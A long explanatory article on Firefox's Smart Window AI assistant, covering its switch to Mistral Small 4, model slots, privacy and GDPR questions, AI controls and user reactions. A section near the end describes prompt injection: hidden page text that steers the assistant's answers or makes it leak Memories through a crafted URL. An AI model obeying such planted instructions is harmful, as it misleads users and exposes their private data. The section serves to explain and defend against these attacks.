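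For Smart Window, the comparison is better evidence of what Mozilla values than of how good Mistral Small 4 is. Summarising one page is much easier than searching a user's history, choosing which pages to open and comparing them, and Mistral Small 4 has a different design from its predecessor. The price advantage has also shrunk, because Mistral Small 4 costs about 60% more per summary than its predecessor did on Google's service. It still costs less than half as much as either rival in the table, though Mozilla uses a cheaper "lite" version of Gemini in Smart Window.

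### Is it better at French?

Mozilla and Mistral both emphasize the model's language support. Mistral says it tunes its models for regional languages and dialects, and Mozilla writes that the companies treated "multilingual and multicultural tuning as a core model feature" instead of adapting an English product for France.

Neither company names a dialect or says how much of this work went into Mistral Small 4. The public version of the model came out six months before the partnership, so any tuning specifically for Firefox would have required a separate version, and the companies haven't announced one. Mistral describes an ongoing effort across its models. Rudra wrote that Mistral had tuned Mistral Small 4 itself on regional languages and dialects, but he gave no evidence beyond the companies' statements.

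Mistral's release post doesn't help. It includes "Multilingual" in a short product label and gives no scores for French, German or any other language.

The claim is still plausible, given Mistral's interest in languages other than English. It is harder to say whether Mistral Small 4 is better at French than the alternatives. Most large models learned from a lot of online French text, so Gemini and Qwen are likely to be competent too.

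Mozilla could settle the matter at little expense by having all the Smart Window models summarise the same French pages and asking French speakers to grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. It could also ask the models the same questions in French and English and measure how much each model's accuracy drops in French.

Dialects such as Quebec French would be a tougher test. In Quebec, *espadrilles* commonly means sneakers, while in France it means canvas shoes with rope soles. If a shopper in Montreal asked the assistant to compare *les espadrilles* from last week, the answer would show whether the model understands local usage.

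The assistant's quality in French depends on the smaller models on the user's computer as well as on Mistral's model. If the smaller models work poorly in French, the assistant may send the question to a search engine or give Mistral's model the wrong pages, even if Mistral's model is excellent in French.

### The three model slots

Smart Window offers three built-in models, each in a labelled slot. Users pick one when they first open Smart Window and can change it later in the assistant or in Firefox's settings.

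| Slot | Mozilla's description | Model in spring 2026 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Quick, short answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, planned for Firefox 152 |
| Flexible | Suits most needs | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Still a Qwen model in September |
| Personalized | Most tailored answers | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Mistral Small 4 in September, according to Rudra |

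The source for the Gemini upgrade is Mozilla's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article*, a bug-tracker request to revise the support page. Early testers had less information about the models they were choosing. In Mozilla's *Update Settings > Assistant model strings*, an employee noted that some model names in the settings were incorrect. Mozilla corrected them in Firefox 151 and added each model's maker.

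Rudra is the only source for Mistral's place in the Personalized slot. Mozilla's request to update the support page for Firefox 155, which struong filed, mentions Mistral but not a slot. Rudra's account is consistent with the number of built-in models, which is still three, so one of the original three must have been removed. Mozilla had warned on its support page that it might remove models at any time.

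The "Personalized" slot is a slightly odd match for Mozilla's stated reasons. All three models can use Memories, but Mozilla recommended gpt-oss-120B to people who want personalised answers more often. If Mozilla followed its usual method, it must have found that Mistral Small 4 uses Memories more readily than Gemini or Qwen, but it hasn't said so. It may have just put the new model in the empty slot and kept the label. Either way, French users who want the model with the best French can't identify it from the label.

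The menu appears to be the same in every country, since Mozilla mentions no national differences. However, Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe*, reported that Mistral's model was becoming the recommended option in the United States and Canada. Mozilla's announcement calls it only "a new AI model" for those countries, though it also says Mozilla can "recommend" Mistral. It would be strange for Mozilla to recommend a French model in North America but not in France, so Belfiore may have meant that the recommendation was new in North America, where people already had the assistant.

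Firefox's recommendation could matter more than the number of models it offers, because most people have no strong opinion about Qwen and Gemini, and many will accept whatever Firefox suggests. It is a separate question whether a short list that Mozilla controls amounts to real competition.

### What happens when Mozilla changes a model

The January 2026 version of Firefox's source code on Searchfox uses Qwen3-235B as the default for people who haven't picked a model. It loads each model's settings from Remote Settings, a Mozilla service that sends new configurations to installed copies of Firefox. Mozilla can therefore change a default without releasing a new version of the browser, which may be part of the reason nobody can say exactly when Mistral's model arrived.

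Mozilla also has to write instructions for each new model. Mozilla's *AI Window Prompts*, a page for developers, describes a collection of prompts with a separate record for each combination of model and feature, such as chatting, naming conversations or creating Memories. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a prompt that works well with gpt-oss-120B might make Mistral's model too wordy or lead it to call the wrong tool. Replacing a model well therefore takes some testing, even though the connection is easy to switch.

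In the January code, if someone's chosen model has no record for a particular feature, Firefox uses the default model for that feature. A person who picked Mistral Small 4 could therefore get answers from it while Qwen named their chats or wrote their Memories, unless Mozilla had also prepared Mistral's model for those jobs.

Once Mozilla removed the records for gpt-oss-120B, the January code would have moved people who had chosen that model to the default, which wasn't necessarily a Mistral model. Mozilla could easily have changed this behavior before September, or written a rule to transfer those users.

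### Using a custom model

People who don't like any of the three built-in models can connect their own in the same part of the settings, under "Assistant model". They need to enter the web address of the service, the name of the model and, if the service requires one, an API key, which is a password that identifies the account to charge.

One online option, OpenRouter, gives access to models from many developers through one account. For models on the user's own computer, Mozilla suggests Lemonade Server as well as Ollama.

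Someone who misses gpt-oss-120B could use an online service, since many companies host open-weight models. An online service would also let people use Mistral's larger models, or pay for Mistral Small 4 themselves. At Mistral's list price, summarizing a hundred web pages a day would cost less than ten cents a day.

People who run a model locally have much less choice. At 8 bits per parameter, a laptop with 16 GB of memory can't hold more than about 12 billion parameters alongside the operating system and Firefox. Models of that size can summarise a page fairly well, but they are more likely to struggle when they have to search the browsing history, open several pages and keep track of what they found.

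Mozilla aims the custom model option at people who are familiar with such tools, and warns of unexpected behaviour. The warning is probably there because each built-in model has its own instructions, and Mozilla can't write and test instructions for every model that users might connect. A custom model therefore probably uses instructions written for a different one.

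## What do the privacy terms promise, and what do they leave open?

Mozilla promises not to keep Smart Window chats or train models on them, and its proxy hides users' IP addresses from the company that runs the model. These are good terms for a free AI assistant. The weak point is that users have only Mozilla's and Mistral's word that the company running the model keeps nothing, because the contract behind the promise is private. Neither Mozilla nor Mistral has said who runs Mistral Small 4 for Firefox, or in which country.

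### Where each promise appears

People who turn on Smart Window accept its terms of use and privacy notice, on top of the general ones for Firefox and Mozilla accounts. Mozilla also explains the feature on support pages, which are easier to read and sometimes go further than the notice.

| Promise | In the privacy notice? | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla doesn't keep chats | Yes, unless the user gives permission | Support pages, Mistral's announcement |
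| The model's operator doesn't keep chats | No | Support pages, Mistral's announcement |
| Mozilla doesn't train models on chats | Yes | Support pages, with an exception for people who opt in |
| The model's operator doesn't train models on chats | No | Main support page |
| The operator sees Mozilla's IP address and not the user's | Yes | Support pages |
| Firefox stores Memories on the user's computer | Yes | Support pages |
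| Firefox stores chats on the user's computer | No | Main support page |
| Mozilla staff read chats only with consent | Yes | Support pages |

The notice doesn't limit how long the model's operator may keep a request. For assurances about retention, users have to rely on the main support page, where Mozilla writes that model providers don't store chat data and that no model in Smart Window learns from it. On the page about model choices, Mozilla answers "No" to the question of whether conversations go to the model providers. That is misleading because, as the next lines explain, a provider may briefly process a conversation without saving it.

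A promise on a support page gives users some protection, because consumer-protection authorities can act against companies that make false claims to their customers. But Mozilla can rewrite a support page at any time, whereas it has promised to announce substantive changes to its privacy notice. Its support pages also go out of date, as happened with the one that said the assistant couldn't act for the user.

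Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*, which covers the whole browser, partly fills the gap. It commits suppliers that receive personal data to handle it according to Mozilla's instructions. If Mozilla has told the operator to delete everything immediately, the operator is contractually required to do so, but users can't read Mozilla's instructions.

Mistral mentions zero data retention in a single clause and lists no exceptions. AI companies often keep requests for a few weeks to look for abuse. A zero-retention agreement normally waives this, but some agreements let the company keep suspicious requests. Mozilla and Mistral could show whether theirs does by publishing one paragraph of the contract.

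### What zero data retention leaves out

Even an operator that stores no prompts has to process them. Because hosted models receive prompts as readable text, Ziade wrote, people "have to trust the provider's privacy policy". He also described ways around this. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can isolate data while a model processes it, often with a slowdown of less than 5%, and the company Flower has built a system that keeps data encrypted on its way to remote chips. Mozilla doesn't describe any protection of this kind in Smart Window, so users depend on the operator to follow its privacy terms.

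"Zero" retention also needs a definition, because some hosts keep a temporary copy of text that customers send repeatedly so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Google Cloud does this automatically for certain open models and charges 90% less for the repeated part, which could save Mozilla a lot of money on long conversations. Whether a short-lived copy counts as retention depends on the contract. Mozilla's wording for Memories could allow one, since Mozilla says it doesn't store or log the data "beyond what is needed to complete the request".

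Mozilla also keeps records of how people use the assistant, even if it doesn't keep what they write. On the product page, Mozilla calls this "limited technical information". The privacy notice has a longer list, which includes settings, approximate location, unique identifiers and interaction data such as clicks. In April 2026, for example, Mozilla began measuring how many Smart Window users opt in to Memories. Under the general Firefox notice, Mozilla normally keeps interaction data for 90 days and personal data for up to 25 months.

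Users can also agree to exceptions by sending Mozilla their chat logs as feedback, which staff may then read. In August, Fast Company Middle East reported that Mozilla doesn't train models on people's interactions "unless users opt in to specific programs". The privacy notice rules out training by Mozilla and contains no such exception. If Mozilla starts such a programme, it will need to change the notice or give participants separate terms.

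Mozilla also reserves the right to run temporary experiments in Smart Window that process additional data, including location and browsing data. It promises to tell users if an experiment would materially change how it handles their information. The additional data it lists doesn't include the content of chats, but the websites someone visits can be just as revealing.

Under the terms of use, users grant Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license" to use, modify and share what they enter, but "solely as necessary to respond to your query". This wouldn't allow Mozilla to publish a chat or train a model on it. It is odd that the licence is permanent, since Mozilla plans to delete the text within seconds.

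### What the operator and Mozilla can learn

The proxy doesn't remove personal details from the text of a request, and some of them are much more sensitive than a delivery address. If someone asks the assistant to explain a blood test result on a clinic's website, the operator will probably receive the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

Mozilla writes on its safety page that the AI service can't "directly identify you or your location". The word "directly" matters because the operator can read the user's city whenever Firefox adds it to a prompt.

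Mozilla can link a request to a person more easily than the operator can. In the code on Searchfox, Firefox attaches a token from the user's Mozilla account to requests for the built-in models, and it seeks permission to use the account's ID. In its instructions for the proxy software, Mozilla says the software is for enforcing budgets and "per-user management". So Mozilla can tell whose request it is handling, at least while the request passes through the proxy.

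Mozilla has been stricter elsewhere in Firefox. When Americans type in the address bar, Firefox requests Mozilla's own suggestions through a relay called OHTTP, which prevents even Mozilla from connecting a query to a person. Mozilla describes this as a general principle of the browser: "not even Mozilla should know which websites you visit". Smart Window is a large exception because Firefox sends browsing history to a Mozilla server to create Memories, and users have to trust Mozilla to delete it.

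An outside company may process that history too. In the Firefox code, requests to create Memories use the same type of connection as chats, and the proxy passes chat text to an outside operator. For Memories, Mozilla's notice mentions only "a Mozilla server." Mozilla might run its own model for Memories, but if it doesn't, the notice fails to disclose an outside operator that many users would want to know about.

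Storing Memories on the user's computer is still useful because there is no central collection for a hacker to steal. But the operator receives any Memory that Firefox adds to a prompt, and Mozilla acknowledges that local storage doesn't hide Memories from other people who use the same computer.

Mozilla and Exa both told Fast Company Middle East that they don't retain information from web searches, which is the same kind of promise Mistral makes.

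### Who runs Mistral Small 4, and where?

Either Mistral or a cloud company such as Google could be running the model, and the public evidence doesn't settle which.

In March, the writer at OMG! Ubuntu asked each of the original models where it was running. Gemini's answer named only Google, as the company that had trained it. Qwen's answer named Alibaba's cloud, and gpt-oss-120B's named OpenAI's. The writer rightly wondered whether to believe these answers. A model has no way to check where it is running and will often produce a plausible guess based on its maker's name.

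For Qwen, the guess was probably wrong. In a set of instructions for the assistant on Searchfox, apparently from the same month, the Qwen model's name ends in "-maas", which Google Cloud uses for open models that it hosts. The setup instructions for Mozilla's proxy also call for a login to Vertex AI, Google's service. Google most likely ran Qwen for Firefox, in which case Alibaba never received anyone's questions.

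Mozilla could have used the same arrangement for Mistral Small 4. It had already tested an earlier Mistral Small on Vertex AI for Shake to Summarize, and Google Cloud's *Mistral AI models* lists several Mistral models available to customers, including Mistral Small 3.1.

Mistral's promise of zero data retention makes more sense if Mistral runs the model itself. Google Cloud says it doesn't share prompts or answers with third parties, including when customers use open models. If Google were the host, Mistral would never see the requests and would have nothing to delete. The wording of one marketing sentence is weak evidence, but it's the only direct statement from either company, and it makes Mistral slightly more likely to be the host.

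It is also unclear which countries the data passes through. Mozilla writes in its general Firefox notice that its servers are in the United States. Unless it has set up a European proxy for Smart Window, a question from Lyon would go there before reaching any model, even one hosted near Paris. If Google is the host, Mozilla can choose a region for stored data, but Google warns that where it processes data may vary. Using a French model therefore doesn't guarantee that French users' data stays in France, which matters for the companies' claim about sovereign AI.

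Neither company cites an outside audit of these arrangements. Mozilla mentions audits in the Firefox notice, but only among its internal compliance activities. Outsiders can read Firefox's code to check what leaves the computer, but an independent auditor would have to inspect the operator's systems and settings to check what the operator keeps.

Mozilla could easily disclose more by adding a "hosted by" row to the table on its page about model choices. The search company DuckDuckGo also offers Mistral Small 4 through its chatbot service, Duck.ai. DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?* names Tinfoil as the host of two other open models.

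### The complaint about earlier browsing

The best-known privacy complaint about Smart Window, from OMG! Ubuntu's March test, concerns Memories that drew on earlier browsing. The writer objected that Firefox had given this history to AI models "without telling me upfront" and called it the creepiest part of the assistant.

He was using an unfinished version that Mozilla hadn't yet turned on for ordinary beta users, so some flaws were to be expected. It is also uncertain how far back the data went, because the writer mentioned "months" at first and "the past year or so" later in the article. But the basic complaint was fair, since people who agree to try an assistant don't necessarily expect it to start by analyzing what they did last month.

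According to OMG! Ubuntu, Mozilla admitted the mistake and said it would change the set-up process so that Memories came only from activity after a user opted in. The article paraphrases Mozilla's reply without quoting it.

Mozilla doesn't seem to have done what the article described, since in May its support page on Memories still allowed for the 60 days of earlier browsing. Mozilla may have changed its mind, since an assistant that knows nothing about its user makes a poor first impression. Or OMG! Ubuntu may have misunderstood, and Mozilla only meant that it would ask for agreement before looking at the history.

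When It's FOSS tested the beta a couple of months later, the set-up process had improved in one respect, because Firefox now showed people the two ticked boxes for chats and browsing. But people can't tell from the second box's label, "Browsing activity across Firefox", that the activity includes the past two months.

Developers had replaced a single switch for Memories with these two settings. To keep the change simple, Mozilla did not carry over people's earlier choice, so early testers who had turned Memories off may have had to turn them off again. This probably affected few people at that stage, but it was a poor shortcut for a company that promotes its assistant as giving users control.

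In September, Mozilla's *AI on your terms* claimed that Smart Window "uses only the context you share with it". A box ticked by default lets it use two months of browsing history, so the claim is true only if leaving the box ticked counts as sharing that history.

### What the legal bases mean in France

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Smart Window in France. A company needs a legal basis for each use it makes of personal data, and Mozilla relies on three:

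| Purpose | Legal bases in Mozilla's notice |
|---|---|
| Creating Memories | Consent, legitimate interest |
| Running the assistant | Contract, consent, legitimate interest |
| Maintaining and improving Smart Window | Contract, consent, legitimate interest |

The "contract" basis covers processing a company must do to provide the service a person signed up for. If someone asks for a page summary, Mozilla has to send the page to a model, so this basis fits well.

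Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. It also requires a clear action. The GDPR's preamble states that a box ticked in advance doesn't count.

"Legitimate interest" allows a company to use data for its own reasons without asking first, as long as those reasons outweigh the effect on the person. People have a right to object. Mozilla says its interest is providing extra features and a more personal experience.

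The legal basis is hardest to determine for Memories. Mozilla claims consent "when you ask Smart Window to remember things about you" or deliberately provide information. But according to its support page in May, users couldn't ask the assistant to create a particular Memory. Firefox creates Memories in the background, mostly without a user's request, so Mozilla must be relying on legitimate interest for most of them.

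That would make the ticked boxes less of a problem under the GDPR, because Mozilla wouldn't need consent. Instead, Mozilla would have to show that its interest in personalising answers outweighs the intrusion of sending weeks of browsing history to a server. People's reasonable expectations are part of this test, and many people choose Firefox because they expect it not to do such things. In Mozilla's favour, it deletes the data after processing, keeps the results on the user's computer and provides an off switch. Its argument is reasonable, but far from certain to succeed.

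A separate EU rule, best known for cookie banners, may be harder to satisfy. A company generally needs consent to read information stored on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. Smart Window works without Memories, so it would be hard to argue that Memories are strictly necessary. If French users see the same ticked boxes that It's FOSS saw, Mozilla's case for complying with this rule looks weak. But It's FOSS tested the beta before the French launch, and Mozilla may have changed the set-up screen for France.

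The GDPR also gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexuality, and a company can't use it on the basis of legitimate interest alone. Browsing history can reveal all of these. Mozilla's filters for sensitive Memories cover health, but Mozilla doesn't say whether they cover religion and politics. The filters may also act too late, blocking a Memory about an illness only after the titles of the medical pages have reached the server.

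French users who want to find out more can write to Mozilla's data protection officer in Brussels or complain to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Mozilla also offers copies of the standard contractual clauses it uses for sending data abroad, EU-approved terms that commit the recipient to European standards.

Anyone in France who has used the assistant with Mistral's model may be able to find out who runs Mistral Small 4 by asking Mozilla. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand the names of the actual companies that received their data, with a few exceptions.

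The GDPR also requires a written contract with any supplier that processes personal data on a company's behalf, and the contract has to let the company audit the supplier. If the operator of Mistral Small 4 is such a supplier, as Mozilla's remarks about instructions suggest, Mozilla should have the right to check that the operator deletes people's chats. Mozilla hasn't said whether it has checked.

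### How the terms compare with the alternatives

Mozilla advertises that, "unlike most AI assistants", Smart Window doesn't keep chat transcripts, train on conversations or sell data. The claim about transcripts seems fair when compared with the assistants in the two best-known rival browsers, Chrome and Edge. At least in 2025, Google normally kept consumers' Gemini chats for 18 months, and Microsoft did the same with Copilot chats. Both companies also used some chats to improve their AI unless people changed a setting. Deleting chats by default is an advantage for Mozilla, even with the open questions about its suppliers.

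People can also use Le Chat, Mistral's own chatbot, in Firefox's ordinary sidebar. There they deal directly with Mistral, under its terms, and Mozilla has no access to the conversation. In Smart Window, Mozilla handles every request but doesn't tell the operator who sent it. That gives someone who trusts Mozilla more than Mistral a reason to prefer Smart Window, although the sidebar chatbot receives much less information about their browsing.

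Mozilla's promises about the operator don't apply to a custom model. The service running the model sees the user's IP address and follows its own rules on storage and training. Mozilla's instructions use a free model on OpenRouter as an example. OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies, so the user may have two sets of terms to read, and the terms for some free models allow logging or training on what people write. A model on the user's own computer avoids this problem.

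### Hidden instructions in web pages

Zero data retention doesn't protect people from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI model in text it will read. The model receives the user's question and the text of a web page together, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from those on the page.

Suppose one of the five sneaker shops adds white text on a white background, instructing AI assistants to describe its shoes as the best. The shopper wouldn't see the instruction, but the model might follow it. A more dangerous page could instruct the model to find private information in the user's Memories or tabs and include it in a web address on the attacker's site. If Firefox then opened that address, the attacker would receive the information.

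An attack like this needs access to private information, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, the programmer who examined Mistral Small 4 on its release, has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Smart Window's assistant has access to browsing history, reads web pages that anyone could have written, and can search the web and open pages in the background.

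Mozilla describes three defences:

- It reduces the number of places where an attacker can put instructions, for example by limiting the length of the tab titles it sends to the assistant.
- It labels conversations that involve private data or untrusted content, so that it can restrict what the assistant does in them.
- It uses techniques to help the assistant distinguish instructions from data.

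Shortening tab titles helps only a little, since an attacker can write anywhere on the page. Training a model to distinguish instructions from data is useful but unreliable, and security researchers have broken many such defences by adapting their attacks to them.

Labelling conversations is the most promising idea, because it can work even when the model follows a hidden instruction. If Firefox refused to open unfamiliar addresses in a conversation that contained private data, the data wouldn't get out. But ordinary requests also mix private data with strangers' text. The sneaker comparison combines the user's browsing history with five shops' web pages, so a very strict rule would stop the assistant from doing what people want it for. Mozilla doesn't specify which actions it restricts.

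Mozilla also publishes no figures on how often attacks succeed. The safety tests it describes measure how often a model refuses harmful requests from users. A model could refuse every such request and still follow instructions hidden on a shopping site. Mozilla admits that safeguards can't completely prevent harmful outcomes.

For now, an attack could do only limited damage because the assistant still can't act on websites. The most likely results are a misleading answer or some closed tabs, and the most serious possibility is a leak of private information. The form-filling feature in Firefox's source code would make attacks more dangerous, since an attacker could try to use a hidden instruction to move personal details from one tab into a form on another. Mozilla has included a review step, but it will only help people who read the form before they send it.

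## Do Firefox users want an AI assistant, and can they refuse it?

Firefox users can block Smart Window completely, and the setting that does this also hides the buttons for opening it. It is hard to tell how many people want the assistant. Mozilla doesn't seem to have published figures for Smart Window's users or waitlist, so most of the evidence comes from people who chose to post an opinion.

### The "AI browser" statement

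Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive in December 2025, after a year running Firefox. In his first post on Mozilla's blog, he wrote that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". He also wrote that AI "should always be a choice", but that did little to calm critics.

PPC Land quoted one user on X who wanted "just an optimized, efficient and secure browser", and another who predicted that Mozilla would lose its most loyal users. A Reddit user wrote an open letter asking the new chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, to forget about AI and fix what was already broken. According to PhoneArena, many others supported the letter, and Enzor-DeMeo replied that in the first quarter of 2026 Firefox would get a switch to turn off all its AI features.

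Jake Archibald, a Mozilla manager, confirmed that staff were already calling this a "kill switch", according to Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’*. Enzor-DeMeo later told CNET that the switch had been on the roadmap and that he "expedited it" because of the complaints, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*.

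The developers of Waterfox, a competing browser based on Firefox, said it would include no LLM, "full stop", according to TechSpot's *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*. The developer of Pale Moon, another competitor, also ruled out AI features for the near future.

Dash (2025) thought Mozilla was right to get involved but had presented its feature badly. Writing in November, the month Mozilla announced AI Window, he argued that scolding people for using the big AI platforms wouldn't work and that someone had to offer them a better alternative.

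Hidde, a former Mozilla employee who had already moved to a version of Firefox without AI, found the features fairly sensible. He wrote that he had sighed at the announcement because of what he associated with "AI", not because of the features or the switch. A switch can't do much about broader objections to AI, such as the amount of energy data centres use.

### What the AI controls switch off

Mozilla met its deadline. It added an AI Controls section to the desktop settings in Firefox 148, which it began releasing on 24 February 2026, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. Users can block features one by one, or turn on "Block AI enhancements" to block them all.

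The table shows what the single switch covers, based on Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* and its main support page for Smart Window.

| Feature | Does the switch block it? |
|---|---|
| Smart Window | Yes |
| Chatbots in the sidebar | Yes |
| Translations, image descriptions in PDFs, tab-group suggestions and key points in link previews | Yes |
| Generative AI features that Mozilla adds later | Yes |
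| Pop-ups that promote Firefox's AI features | Yes |
| Extensions that contact an outside AI service | No |
| Older machine learning that sorts, ranks or personalises things | No |
| AI on websites and search engines | No |

Firefox also deletes any models it has downloaded for the blocked features, and it keeps the setting when it updates. Users can still allow individual features, such as translations.

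The switch is fairly thorough within Firefox, but it doesn't remove AI from websites. Someone who turns it on and then searches with Google may still see an AI-written summary above the results. Users also have to find the switch themselves, since Mozilla makes AI features available by default.

### How to start Smart Window, and how to get rid of it

Smart Window starts only when the user chooses "New Smart Window" from the Firefox menu or converts an open window. The user also has to sign in to a Mozilla account and finish a short set-up. Converting a window keeps its tabs open, and the user can switch back at any time.

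Since Firefox 151.0.2, users who have finished the setup can also make Smart Window their default. Firefox then uses it when the browser starts and when they open a link from another program. If Smart Window is unavailable, Firefox opens a Classic Window.

People who ignore Smart Window will keep seeing ways to open it, such as the menu item. To remove these, they must select "Blocked" next to Smart Window in AI Controls or use the single switch. Mozilla says people who block a feature won't receive notifications or prompts about it again. Adam Fishman, Mozilla's vice-president of product, made the same promise about the single switch in Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, saying it was for people who don't want to see even "a marketing message".

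Mozilla hasn't always kept AI features out of Classic Windows. In August, someone testing a pre-release version of Firefox 156 reported in the feedback thread started by laustin that an AI shortcut appeared when they selected text in a Classic Window, though clicking it did nothing. This was probably a bug, but such bugs annoy people who have declined the AI assistant.

### How many people have blocked AI?

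About 1% of users turned off AI completely and 3% turned off specific features in the months after Mozilla released the controls, according to Enzor-DeMeo's *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026). He wrote that "almost nobody used" the switch. He had given CNET the same figures by June, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the figures covered both phones and computers.

These figures come from Mozilla, which hasn't explained how it counted, but they include people who never post on forums. Going by them, the angriest users in December seem to have been a small minority. The Next Web put Firefox's total at about 200 million users a month, so even 1% would be around 2 million people, and another 3% around 6 million.

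The figures are weak evidence that the other 96% want AI. Most people rarely open their browser's settings, and many may not know the switch exists. Some of the strongest opponents, like Hidde, had already left for another browser and wouldn't have been counted. If Mozilla used the technical data Firefox sends back, it would also have missed people who turn off that reporting, who are probably more likely than average to block AI.

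The figures are also very weak evidence about Smart Window, because when Enzor-DeMeo first gave them, most people had to join a waitlist to use the assistant. Users were mainly deciding about features such as translation and link previews.

Enzor-DeMeo wrote that most people found features such as translation useful, and that they were more likely to turn off those that "felt closer to generative AI". That isn't encouraging for Smart Window, which Mozilla itself calls its most integrated AI experience. (He described translation as machine learning, while Mozilla's support page says that Firefox uses generative AI for it. Perhaps users aren't the only ones who find the categories confusing.)

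Mozilla could learn much more from the share of people who finish the set-up and still use Smart Window a month later. In June it reported 1.5 million sign-ups and about 800,000 active users for another new feature, Firefox's built-in VPN, which hides a user's internet address from websites. It gave no similar numbers for Smart Window, perhaps just because the beta was small at the time, but the beta has since opened much more widely.

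### What beta testers reported

By late September, the feedback thread on Mozilla's forum had 98 replies. Some were from Mozilla staff and some people posted more than once, so fewer than 98 users gave opinions. The sample is also biased. People who volunteer to test an AI assistant probably like AI more than most Firefox users do, but people are also more likely to write when something goes wrong. Anyone could also comment without having tried the assistant.

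The most common complaint was about the box on the New Tab page, which sends text to either the assistant or a search engine. One person typed "Command A+", the name of an AI model, to search the web for it. The assistant replied that this wasn't a recognised Firefox feature and asked whether they meant a keyboard shortcut. Other people's questions for the assistant went to Google. One of them, who cared about privacy, felt this was the worst possible outcome. Several people suggested having one key for searching and another for asking the assistant.

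Some testers got no answers. One asked for a comparison of Samsung and LG televisions and never got a result, and another got the same error from all three models. People also disliked that Smart Window replaced their colour theme with its own purple one. In May, an employee acknowledged in laustin's thread that testers often complained about the assistant's sidebar opening by itself. Users can now turn off this automatic opening.

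One tester looked at what the assistant was doing in the background and found that it read only about 10,000 characters of a web page, or very roughly 1,700 words, so its summaries of long pages left a lot out. A reader wouldn't necessarily notice that half of an article was missing. Mozilla may have changed this limit since.

The assistant suggests questions when its sidebar is open. One tester switched from research to their personal email and saw suggestions based on what was there. When they opened a payment receipt, the assistant offered to plan a trip to a festival. They had read Mozilla's privacy documents and thought that nothing would go to a model until they pressed Enter. Another tester, who ran a model on their own computer, saw that Firefox contacted it for new suggestions on every page visit. With Mozilla's built-in models, those requests presumably go through the Mozilla proxy.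 People can avoid this by closing the sidebar before opening anything private.

Some people also praised the feature. One called it "very thoughtfully implemented", and another had been getting "some spot-on responses of late". A third thought Firefox would fall behind without a private AI assistant of its own. Even the favourable comments often included requests for features such as image uploads, keyboard shortcuts and control over how long a model reasons.

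### Two hands-on reviews

Reviewers from two Linux news sites tried Smart Window before Mistral joined, and they disagreed.

A writer for OMG! Ubuntu tested the assistant in a beta of Firefox 149 on a Mac in March, after failing to get it to work on Linux. He asked questions about his own website so that he could easily spot mistakes. The answers mostly reworded Google's search results and added confident claims with little substance. He disliked the idea of AI as the main way to browse, objected to the assistant's use of his earlier history, and said he wouldn't use the feature.

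Sourav Rudra, a reviewer at It's FOSS, tested the assistant in Firefox 151.0.2 on Ubuntu Linux a couple of months later. He asked about an imaginary personal situation, had the assistant summarise one of his own articles, and looked for food to serve with shawarma, then asked whether the suggested pairings were authentic. One answer took a while, but he found the quality good throughout and saw no major mistakes. His approval is somewhat more convincing because he prefers to keep AI out of Firefox "on most days".

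The difference could reflect two months of improvements, but the tests were also different. Rudra asked the assistant to summarise text and answer open-ended questions, which most language models do well. OMG! Ubuntu's writer asked for facts he already knew. Neither reviewer counted errors or compared the assistant with a rival, and each review is one person's experience.

### The main objections and Mozilla's replies

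#### AI takes effort away from the browser

One critic in the thread argued that AI takes resources away from making Firefox work. They added that copying more successful browsers wouldn't win over those browsers' users, but a browser without AI would stand out.

Fishman answered in his interview with Techlore that Mozilla has never "sat on the sidelines" when something big was changing how people use the web. The Next Web quoted Enzor-DeMeo's warning that the internet could become "more closed off" if people come to reach it through AI. These are reasons to work on AI, but they don't address what that work takes away from the rest of Firefox. Outsiders can't tell how much that is, because Mozilla hasn't said how many engineers work on Smart Window.

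Fishman also said that Anthropic's Claude Opus found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. That is a good argument for using AI to build a browser, but it has little to do with whether the browser needs an assistant.

#### It should be an extension

Another tester wanted Mozilla to give extensions the access that Smart Window needs, "and then we take this mess out of Firefox". People who wanted the assistant could then install it as an extension, and other developers could build competing ones.

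The most practical objection is probably that outside developers should be able to offer an assistant like Smart Window. Extensions can already ask for permission to read a user's tabs and history, and Firefox lets some of them use its built-in AI. Mozilla usually replies that Smart Window is separate and optional, and that other windows work as before. That addresses the worry about being forced to use it, but not the objection about outside developers.

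A milder proposal was to split Smart Window into parts, so that people could use the history search without also getting a new theme and New Tab page. Mozilla has moved a little in this direction by letting people stop the sidebar from opening automatically.

#### The cloud and the compulsory account

One person liked what they had read about privacy, but called it "a bait and switch" when they found they had to sign in. Another said they trusted Mozilla a lot but gave up at the sign-in screen. A third was unhappy that Mozilla didn't disclose which data centres process requests.

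Mozilla responds mainly with its privacy terms. One tester suggested dropping the account requirement for people who use only local models, which seems reasonable because their chats cost Mozilla almost nothing.

Fishman told Techlore that Firefox has an AI model that runs on the user's device and sends no data elsewhere. That is a fair defence of features such as image descriptions for blind people, his example, but not of Smart Window's three built-in chat models, which all run on servers.

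### How people reacted to Mistral

Before the deal, a tester in the same thread wished for "more model options than just Google, Alibaba, and OpenAI" and named Mistral first. Another complained that Chinese models censor topics related to China, a reason to want an alternative to Qwen.

The first commenter who had apparently used Mistral in Smart Window was less enthusiastic. This person was testing Firefox 156 and had connected a custom model, but reported in August that the assistant still used Mistral for searches, "which often results in long waits". That version was unfinished, so it isn't a fair test of speed. The post suggests that some testers had Mistral about a month before the announcement.

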